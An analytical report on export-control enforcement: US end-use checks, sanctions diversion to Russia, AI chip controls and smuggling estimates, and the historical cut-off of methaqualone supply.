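Suppose an American company ships electronic components to a distributor in Hong Kong. A specialist in the United States, searching export records, licences and intelligence reports for signs of risk, picks out the shipment and proposes a check. Once a supervisor approves it, the bureau contacts the distributor, the local government or both, and an officer arranges a date. This notice gives a dishonest buyer some time to prepare. The officer visits the distributor, tries to account for the components, collects evidence such as photographs and invoices, and recommends one of three ratings:

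- **Favourable:** the buyer is using the goods in line with the licence and US export rules.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or diversion to another user or place.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or could not show where the goods had gone.

The specialist has five days to record the result, and a supervisor decides the final rating. A favourable rating ends the matter. If the rating is unfavourable, the specialist must open a lead, which may become a criminal or administrative case, and add the distributor to an internal watch list, which brings closer screening of later licence applications. An unverified distributor also goes on the watch list, and the specialist can nominate it for the Unverified List, which brings closer scrutiny of its shipments.

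### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The United States recorded 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the bureau approved 642 post-shipment verifications of those exports, or about one for every 14,600. The rate ranged from one in 33,000 in 2022 to one in 8,000 in 2023.

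Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open months or years later, including 23 that officers had never carried out, on goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, and in five they had not opened an investigative lead. Managers learned about the backlog only from the auditors, because the bureau's case system sent no reminders and supervisors had to look up each check by hand.

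The rate makes the checks look weaker than they are. The 9.3 million exports include many ordinary goods that nobody would want to inspect, and specialists try to choose the risky ones to check. Suppose 10,000 of those exports were illicit. If the bureau picked 642 exports at random, it would probably find one illicit export or none. If one in ten of the specialists' choices was illicit, they would find about 64. Each discovery could also hinder later purchases by the same buyer, if somebody added that buyer to the watch list.

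### What the Russia-related ratings can show

How well specialists choose what to check therefore matters more than the overall rate. An earlier audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, published in May 2026, examined checks mainly concerning Russia or Belarus. The United States was already refusing licences for sensitive exports to both countries, so specialists looked for shipments to other places that buyers might forward to Russia or Belarus.

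| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

About 80% of the checks were favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified. These shares don't measure how often buyers divert exports in general, because specialists chose shipments that looked suspicious, and problems should be more common among those than in trade as a whole. An unverified buyer may be a smuggler who has vanished or an honest company that refused the visit. A favourable rating covers only the day of the visit, and the buyer can resell the goods afterwards.

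The share of unfavourable ratings rose from 1% in 2022 to 7% in 2023. Specialists may have become better at choosing targets, or more buyers may have been diverting goods as Russia lost its usual suppliers.

To estimate the true diversion rate, the bureau would have to choose some shipments to check at random. These checks would find few cases if diversion is rare. If buyers diverted one shipment in 100, for example, officers would find only about five cases in 500 random visits, which is a third of the checks they make in a typical year. A smaller random sample would still be useful for testing whether the specialists choose shipments better than chance.

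The audit gives reasons to doubt that the eight specialists choose targets consistently. Most did not say whether they used the bureau's guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment. They searched millions of records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

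The ratings are also poorly documented. Auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report.

Follow-up was worse. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a prompt watch-list entry. In 23 cases the entry took more than a year, and in 15 it was never made. One company, supposedly in Hong Kong, had no premises there and did not answer the bureau's request to visit. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. The bureau blamed staff turnover for such omissions and a heavy workload for the late watch-list entries. Both explanations are believable, but a check achieves little if a buyer that fails it can keep ordering.

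### Staff, penalties and deterrence

The bureau replied that comparing its checks with all US exports is misleading, because most exports fall outside its authority and others, such as farm goods, pose little security risk. It also disputed the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, since the auditors had looked only at end-use checks. It accepted that the checks needed improvement.

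Its main defence was a lack of resources. In 2022 and 2023 the bureau had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. They handled about 1,500 checks a year worldwide, with some help from agents who travelled from the United States. By fiscal year 2025 the total had risen to 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of these took place before shipment, so the rest could reveal diversion only after the goods had left.

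The bureau's budget has grown, but most of its new posts were not for export controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that funding rose by 52% after inflation between 2013 and 2024, and funded posts increased from 403 to 585. Of the 182 new posts, 104 went to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign suppliers. Export enforcement gained 76 posts, an increase of 44%, and end-use checks rose by 46% between 2013 and 2023. Licensing gained one post, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53%. The bureau last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, so it cannot easily show how many more officers it needs.

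The inspector general asked the bureau to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. The bureau refused, arguing that a target would tempt officers to rush. A quota does carry that risk, but the bureau already sets yearly targets for checks, and it could estimate how many checks adequate coverage would require without making anyone meet that number.

The best argument for such a small program is that it deters diversion. A buyer does not know which shipments the bureau will check, and it could lose access to American goods after a bad result. The threat can influence many companies that no officer visits. It should work best on established distributors, which have years of business to lose. A front company set up for a few deals has much less to lose, and its owners can replace it, as buyers for weapons programs did in the 1980s.

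Nearly 20% of Russia-related checks were not favourable, which the bureau cites as proof that checks work. These results show that officers found violations and dubious buyers, but not how many others behaved better because they feared a visit. The auditors concluded that the bureau has no real ability to measure how much checks improve compliance.

Penalties have recently become much larger, which should strengthen deterrence. The bureau reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Cadence Design Systems alone accounted for $95 million. These totals don't measure how well end-use checks work, because investigators have many other sources of information. The bureau's claim that its controls kept sensitive goods from being diverted is hard to accept, since the same report describes an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China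 through companies in Southeast Asia.

### How much trade found another route to Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, 35 Western and allied countries banned exports that had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs records to compare restricted and unrestricted goods before and after the invasion. They allowed for changes that affected all of a country's trade with Russia or demand for a particular product.

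Russia's direct imports of restricted goods fell by 55% on average, and the decline had reached 72% by the end of 2023. But its imports of the same products rose by 138% from ten places on better terms with Russia, including China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. The increase began within a month or two of each ban. Russia's total imports of restricted products still fell by 27%.

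Egorov and colleagues conclude that the new routes made up for about half of the loss. This displacement share could be lower, because the 55% fall is in trade with the sanctioning countries alone, while the 27% fall is in trade with all countries, which is a larger total. It could also be higher, because when the team compared the months just before and after each ban, direct imports fell by 59% but total imports by only 18%.

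Russian customs forms record where goods were made as well as where they were shipped from. About two-thirds of the increase from the ten places was goods made in sanctioning countries, and only a small part was goods the ten made themselves. Much of the displaced trade was therefore diversion of Western products, which end-use checks are supposed to catch.

The lost imports reduced the revenue of Russian companies that had relied on restricted goods by about 13% relative to other companies. Companies with military contracts did no better than the rest, although the government had strong reasons to protect them.

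### The routes

Central Asia and the Caucasus attracted attention first. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, found that EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose as direct exports to Russia collapsed. A later version of the study identifies another channel, in which goods declared as bound for neighbouring countries travel through Russia and never arrive.

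These routes grew quickly from a small base. Simola (2023), in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, found that the two regions still supplied only a moderate share of such imports in the first half of 2023, and that China was by far the largest supplier. However, IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* reports that shipments of some critical goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose further in 2025. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border without customs inspection. Because Russian customs data cover this trade poorly, Egorov and colleagues repeated their analysis with other countries' export records, and found an even larger fall in total imports.

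Turkey has also become a more important supplier to Russia. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) report in *Working Around Sanctions* that Russian imports of restricted products rose by 224% from Turkey and 1,012% from Armenia after February 2022, although both countries still account for a small share of the total. For some products, the two countries' purchases from sanctioning countries rose along with their sales to Russia, a sign of re-export.

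Hong Kong is especially important for computer chips. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Hong Kong took over most of the trade in two major categories of chips that Western and allied countries used to supply directly. Mainland China replaced Western suppliers of many other electronic parts but not of these chips, so those passing through Hong Kong may still be mostly Western or allied products.

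The Gulf is the hardest route to measure because the United Arab Emirates has not published the relevant trade data. Even good data on Western exports to the Emirates, Turkey or Hong Kong would not show how much is diverted. All three import far more of these goods than Russia does, so a diverted shipment is hard to distinguish from purchases for local use.

### Did the most important parts get through?

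The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan keep a common list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia needs most for its weapons, including chips, bearings and machine tools. Studies of these goods disagree sharply:

- Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half in value and had not recovered by 2025.
- Emlinger and Lefebvre find that, by 2023, other suppliers had fully made up for lost Western sales in 73% of the listed categories, compared with 37% of all restricted products.
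- Egorov and colleagues find no significant fall in imports of a separate list of critical components, drawn up by Ukrainian military intelligence. The value of these imports may even have risen relative to other goods.

Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Emlinger and Lefebvre count categories, so a minor category that recovered matters as much as a major one that did not. Risinger and Hilgenstock add up dollar values but rely on what other countries say they exported to Russia. They estimate that their data cover 97–98% of the trade, but exporters who fear sanctions have a reason to hide their sales, and data from the Emirates are missing. Russian customs records should better capture goods that took an indirect route.

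Imports of critical parts therefore probably fell by less than half, at least up to 2023. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. But Russia's demand for these parts rose sharply during the war, so its factories may have been short of them even if imports held steady.

### What a higher price achieves

Restricted goods have become more expensive, though how much depends on the comparison. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports Bank of Finland research on Chinese goods subject to export controls.

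| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Moscow Times | Prices of controlled Chinese goods, 2021–2024 | Up 87% for Russia, 9% for other buyers |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Price of critical goods from the same country, before and after the invasion | Up 122% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia and China's other customers, critical goods, 2025 | Russia paid about 300% more |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia's suppliers and the world market, critical goods | Russia paid less than 50% more for most of the war |
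| Egorov and colleagues | Restricted and other products, average value by weight | No extra increase |

These results are less contradictory than they look, because Russia switched to cheaper suppliers. Before the war, goods from sanctioning countries cost on average 78% more than goods of the same type from elsewhere. Russia's average price could therefore stay about the same even when the new suppliers raised their prices. Russian buyers were paying more for each supplier's goods and probably getting worse ones. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) also describes a shift towards lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan.

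The 300% figure needs some caution because Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps for better versions or smaller orders. But the gap grew as Russia came to depend on China. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that Russia's import prices rose by 13% on average, while transport and insurance costs rose by only about 3%. They attribute most of the rest to suppliers' larger profit margins.

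Higher prices reduce how much Russia can buy for the war. With a fixed budget for controlled Chinese goods, it could buy 42% less after an 87% price increase than after a 9% increase. Russia may also have bought fewer critical components even though its spending on them did not fall. If their prices rose by 122%, the same spending would buy less than half as many parts, unless part of the increase reflects a switch to better versions.

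But Russia can increase its budget. Suppose a missile costs $1 million to build and contains $20,000 of restricted electronics. A 122% increase in the price of those electronics would add $24,400, or about 2.4%, to the cost of the missile, which a government at war would surely pay. Russia increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools even though it was paying China about 300% more than other customers did. High margins also attract new sellers, as they do in the drug trade.

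Pressure on banks may do more than higher prices alone. In December 2023 the United States threatened penalties against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China, but EconPol reports that payment difficulties reduced Russian imports in the following months despite strong demand. A front company that fails an end-use check is easy to replace, but its replacement still needs a bank willing to take the payment.

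## What have export controls on AI chips achieved so far?

US export controls have probably left China with much less AI computing power than it would otherwise have. Even so, Chinese companies have built models only months behind the best American ones, using smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, Chinese-made chips and more efficient algorithms. Smuggled chips may provide about a third of China's AI computing power.

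### The rules since 2022

The controls cover the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. The first rules set performance limits, and Nvidia responded with weaker chips for China that stayed just under them. It cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). When the U.S. government restricted those chips too, Nvidia designed the H20. These chips resemble designer precursors in that Nvidia designed them to fall outside the controls.

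| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | The rules expand to cover the A800 and H800 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration drops in May |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 |
| August 2025 | The government approves H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds |
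| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of refusal for the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | New licence rules cover data centres that serve Chinese companies, and chip exports to five more countries |

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and guard against misuse by the buyer or its remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that the change could allow exports of up to one million chips.

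Actual sales were much smaller, partly because China itself restricted imports. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter before halting shipments (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At $25,000 each, a typical price for the similar H100, that would be about 96,000 chips, a tenth of the number the rule could have allowed.

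The November rule covers five countries where US officials see a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip can count as two or more.

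A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore estimated the same total twice, once from each end:

- **Diversion.** The team listed cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for cases nobody has discovered. If investigators and reporters find a quarter of all diverted chips, for example, 100,000 confirmed chips imply a total of 400,000.
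- **Resale.** The team multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year, which could be anything from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
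| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. Their share of China's total would be about a fifth at the bottom of the combined range and more than half at the top.

The two methods' rough agreement is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because both rely heavily on journalism and share several cases. Averaging them narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are largely unrelated. The team's estimate of the detection rate, about 25%, is also partly a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

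Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversion, one involving Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

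*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a somewhat higher independent estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s. This estimate is within Epoch AI's range, and it may include most of another year of smuggling.

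Smuggling seems to have tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Tighter rules were part of the reason. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, when Nvidia could not sell the H20 there. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price, which gives sellers a strong reason to smuggle.

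### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant.

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Company-1 claimed to be the final user, but allegedly had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Prosecutors say most of the servers went there, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

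The defendants allegedly kept thousands of non-working dummy servers to show to anyone who came to check. The manufacturer's auditors visited in August 2025. In December, Sun allegedly helped set up dummies for a Commerce Department inspection and lied to the officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

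If the allegations are true, an officer who only counts boxes and serial numbers can miss a very large fraud. A check that the servers are running real workloads would be harder to fool. More frequent visits would help less, although the Bureau of Industry and Security makes few of them.

The case also suggests that a few large schemes may supply most of the smuggled chips. If so, shutting them down could cause a sharp shortage, as closing companies that diverted methamphetamine precursors did in 1995 and 2007. Those shortages were mostly temporary, and a chip shortage could be too if new smugglers emerged. Prosecutors are still bringing cases. Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). In early October, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300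 million worth of servers to China.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet without breaking US rules. This displaced computing to other countries, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. Epoch AI's figures exclude this rented computing power, so they understate the total available to Chinese companies.

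Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to buy AI chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security restated the requirement in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

In August the Bureau was reviewing how Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, links the review to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew attention to the practice. The Bureau's new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

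The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, whether they are in one data centre or in several that work together as one. Small customers can therefore keep renting, but a company training a leading model needs many thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

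The expected rule may have led Chinese AI firms to rent more chips abroad in the short term. Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity before Washington acted, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

China's policy also favours foreign data centres. When it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, it required each company to keep most of its allocation outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The new US rule could therefore restrict the use of even those chips that the United States had agreed to sell.

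For the United States, a rented chip is less worrying than a smuggled one because the data centre's owner can cut off a customer and the host government can inspect the building. In the earlier formula for net harm, h is below one for rented chips. Stopping rentals could make matters worse if it sends the same customers to smugglers, although smuggling chips into China is riskier and more expensive than renting them.

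### Chinese chips

Chinese chipmakers have gained most of their home market, but they still produce little computing power by world standards. The Institute for Progress estimated in March 2026 that one million exported chips, mostly H200s, would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so China's expected output was roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

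Market share is a poor measure of China's self-sufficiency in AI chips, because Chinese companies can dominate sales with a small number of weaker chips if Nvidia sells almost nothing there legally.

Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative, has also depended on foreign technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2025 that Huawei had developed the Ascend chips in violation of US controls. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts see high-bandwidth memory, which quickly supplies data to AI chips, as a critical bottleneck for China. It also describes gaps in the controls that helped Chinese producers. For example, US rules did not list some factories with ties to Huawei, and companies could stockpile equipment before new controls took effect.

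China's position is similar to Iraq's in the late 1980s, when Iraq was learning to make its own chemical precursors but still needed foreign equipment. The chip controls have an advantage over the chemical ones, because chipmaking machines come from fewer suppliers than chemical plants do.

### Getting more from each chip

Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's current model in about 15 months, though it would still be behind if the rival had improved in the meantime.

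The American company Anthropic reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in AI capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

If an H100 completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is 22 times what those chips would provide. By Epoch's conversion, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 would provide nearly as much computing power as the 30,000 H100s.

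Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a large Chinese company from training one advanced model, provided it has comparable algorithms. They can do more to limit how many experiments its researchers run and how many customers it serves. Anthropic still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that can run fewer experiments will probably find fewer improvements on its own.

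It is unclear how much of China's progress in efficiency is a response to the controls. A shortage of chips gives engineers a stronger reason to use them efficiently, but American companies also want cheaper models and have found many of the same savings. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for efficient models, trained on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

### The American lead and Chinese self-sufficiency

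The best evidence that the controls helped the United States is China's small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or 8–9% of the world total. China has rich technology companies and many engineers, so it would almost certainly have bought more chips if it could have.

How much AI computing power China would have had without controls is a guess, and the share of the shortfall that smuggling replaced depends on that guess. China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. If it would otherwise have held 20% of the world's AI computing power, or about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, the shortfall was 3.2 million and smuggling replaced about a fifth of it. If it would have held only 10%, the shortfall was about 1 million and smuggling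 replaced about two-thirds. Counting computing power rented abroad would raise either share.

The effect on capability is smaller and harder to measure. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. Without the controls, China might have caught up completely, or it might have trailed by the same amount for other reasons.

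The controls very likely gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, as critics argue. Chinese AI companies had little reason to accept weaker domestic chips while they could get better ones, and chipmakers improve by producing at scale for demanding buyers. The controls may have sped up China's effort to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, but that effort began in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rules.

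Some critics also think that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on American technology. The relaxation of the rules since 2025 has partly tested this idea, and the results so far are discouraging. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing restricted imports of both, even though Chinese companies wanted to buy them. Beijing is therefore unlikely to abandon its own chip industry if offered more American chips.

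The critics could reply that the controls led Beijing to act this way. Washington had restricted and then released the H20 within a few months, so depending on American chips had become a clear risk. That may explain some of China's reluctance, but it also means lifting the controls now would not restore the earlier dependence. China would probably buy enough Nvidia chips to cover its shortage while continuing to build its own industry.

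## When does control of an input succeed?

Input controls seem to work best when the input comes from a few producers that are hard to replace, substitutes for it are poor and new capacity is slow to build. This is the supply concentration hypothesis. The strongest reported success is the American campaign against methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude. Having few producers is not enough, however, because their governments also have to cooperate, and a large lawful trade makes an input much harder to cut off.

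### A simple model of price

Suppose a control raises the cost of buying from the usual source by t per unit, through smuggling, bribes or the risk of arrest. The next-best source costs s more than the usual one did. Buyers choose whichever is cheaper, so once the alternative can meet demand:

Price rise ≈ the smaller of t and s

Suppose an input costs $100 a kilo, a control adds $60 (t), and a foreign producer can deliver the same input for $120, or $20 more than the original price (s). Buyers switch to the foreign producer, and the price rises by only $20. Harsher penalties that doubled t to $120 would change nothing, because nobody uses the old source any more. If the foreign producer charged $200, buyers would stay with the old source and pay $60 extra to evade the control. The model therefore predicts evasion when t is below s and displacement when t is above s.

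The rule is approximate because a seller with little competition can charge more than its costs. But it fits Freylejer and Orr's finding that US limits on cold medicine more than doubled local methamphetamine producers' costs, while imports offset most of the effect on price.

An input with few producers has a large t, because officials can reach them all, and an input with poor substitutes has a large s. A control has a lasting effect on price only if both t and s are large.

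### How a temporary shortage arises

Until the alternative source expands, the price can rise well above the minimum that source charges. Suppose a control closes the usual source completely. Buyers had been using 1,000 kilos a month at $100 a kilo, and they buy five kilos less a month for every extra dollar per kilo. The alternative source charges at least $120 a kilo. It can supply 400 kilos in the first month, and its capacity grows by 100 kilos each month after that.

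| Month | Available (kilos) | Price | Reduction in use (kilos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $220 | 600 |
| 2 | 500 | $200 | 500 |
| 3 | 600 | $180 | 400 |
| 4 | 700 | $160 | 300 |
| 5 | 800 | $140 | 200 |
| 6 onwards | 900 | $120 | 100 |

The five-month shortage prevents the use of 2,000 kilos, as much as the lasting $20 price increase prevents in 20 months. If the alternative source had stayed at 400 kilos for another year, the shortage would have prevented the use of another 7,200 kilos. A slow recovery in supply can therefore reduce use more than a high final price does.

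A shortage also affects drug production more than a moderate price rise does, because chemicals are usually a small part of a drug's retail price. Gene Haislip, who ran the DEA's chemical controls, told the American documentary series Frontline that after the 1989 law, ephedrine sold for almost as much per kilo as cocaine. Some traffickers burgled suppliers to get it.

The time producers need to rebuild may also explain why the reported cocaine and heroin shortages lasted longer than most methamphetamine shortages. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine producers can easily move or change their method, while cocaine and heroin producers have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot move as easily.

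### How the United States cut off methaqualone

Methaqualone was a finished drug, not a precursor, but traffickers used it as an input. They bought the powder in bulk and pressed it into counterfeit Quaalude tablets.

*Quaalude*, an essay on the drug history blog Points, recounts that the American company William H. Rorer began selling the drug in 1965 as a sleeping pill with no record of addiction. By the end of 1973 the government had put it under strict control, and the DEA then lowered the amount companies could make each year. Thefts and compliant doctors kept the illicit market going, and some clinics sold prescriptions for about $100.

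Counterfeit Quaaludes then arrived from Colombia. American companies were legally making about seven tons of methaqualone a year when Haislip noticed that the authorities had seized that much in three or four weeks. According to Frontline's *The Quaalude Lesson*, the DEA ranked Quaalude second to marijuana among illegally used drugs by 1981, and estimated that 80–90% of the world's methaqualone went into the illegal trade.

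Colombia did not make the powder, so Haislip set out to find who did. Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs* describes his search, drawing on his unpublished memoir. In August 1980 he asked customs officers in the port of Barranquilla to seize a shipment and its paperwork. About a month later they seized four tonnes, which a Hamburg broker had bought from a Hungarian state company. The next shipment seized, of more than 750 kilos, had come from China through Hong Kong, which surprised everyone at the DEA.

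Hungary was the world's largest producer of the drug but did not use it at all. Haislip took his evidence to Budapest in January 1981, and within days the Hungarian government announced that it would stop production. It also recalled a shipment that had already reached Switzerland. The DEA cut off supplies from West Germany and Austria in the same way, by showing each government evidence about its own companies.

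China took much longer. Its output had risen from four tonnes in 1979 to 36 tonnes in 1980, all of it for export. Chinese officials were friendly when Haislip met them in February 1981, but a year of messages through the US embassy achieved nothing. In March 1982 he wrote a memo for the DEA's press officer about China's role, which was still classified. Within weeks a journalist had the text, newspapers were reporting the story, and the Chinese ambassador was asking about it in Washington. China announced export restrictions on 18 October 1982.

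The United States also ended its own lawful supply of methaqualone. Accounts differ on whether the last American manufacturer stopped making it in 1981 or later, but by the end of 1984 the law allowed the drug only for research.

### Did the closures end the epidemic?

The National Narcotics Intelligence Consumers Committee's *Narcotics Intelligence Estimate 1984*, a joint report by US agencies, gives these figures for methaqualone:

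| | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital emergencies | 3,629 | 2,764 | 1,611 | 885 |
| Deaths | 165 | 74 | 49 | 11 |
| Street price of a genuine tablet | $4–6 | $5–8 | $5–8 | $4–15 |
| Illegal US laboratories seized | 13 | 7 | 10 | 4 |

Emergencies fell by 76% in three years and deaths by 93%. The emergency figures are more reliable because they come from hospitals that reported consistently, whereas New York City's death records were incomplete after 1981.

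China's restrictions can't have started the decline, because they came only in October 1982 and emergencies had already fallen by 24% that year. Hungary's decision is a more likely cause of the early fall, along with the pressure on American doctors and manufacturers. The decline then sped up to 42% in 1983 and 45% in 1984, as we would expect if China's restrictions had an effect.

Falling demand explains some of the drop in methaqualone emergencies. Doctors were already moving to other sleeping pills, and sedatives were losing popularity among young people. Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of American school students, found that barbiturate use in the final year of school fell from 10.7% in 1975 to 2.8% in 1992. Tranquilliser use fell by three-quarters between 1977 and 1992. At those average rates, use would have fallen by between a fifth and a quarter in three years. The drop in methaqualone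 emergencies was more than three times as large, although hospital visits and school surveys measure different things.

Prices also suggest a shortage. The top price of a genuine tablet more than doubled, whereas a fall in demand alone should have made tablets cheaper. Wholesale prices changed much less, so this evidence is not conclusive.

Some users switched to other sedatives without knowing it. By 1984 most tablets sold as Quaaludes were fakes containing drugs such as diazepam or barbiturates. If these had simply replaced methaqualone, harm from other sedatives should have risen, yet emergencies and deaths involving diazepam fell by 10% that year. The displaced harm therefore seems to have been small.

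Other sedatives may even have helped the control succeed. Users can give up a drug more easily when it has good substitutes, even though traffickers struggle when the inputs for making it have only poor ones. According to Points, methaqualone was much like other sleeping pills, which were plentiful.

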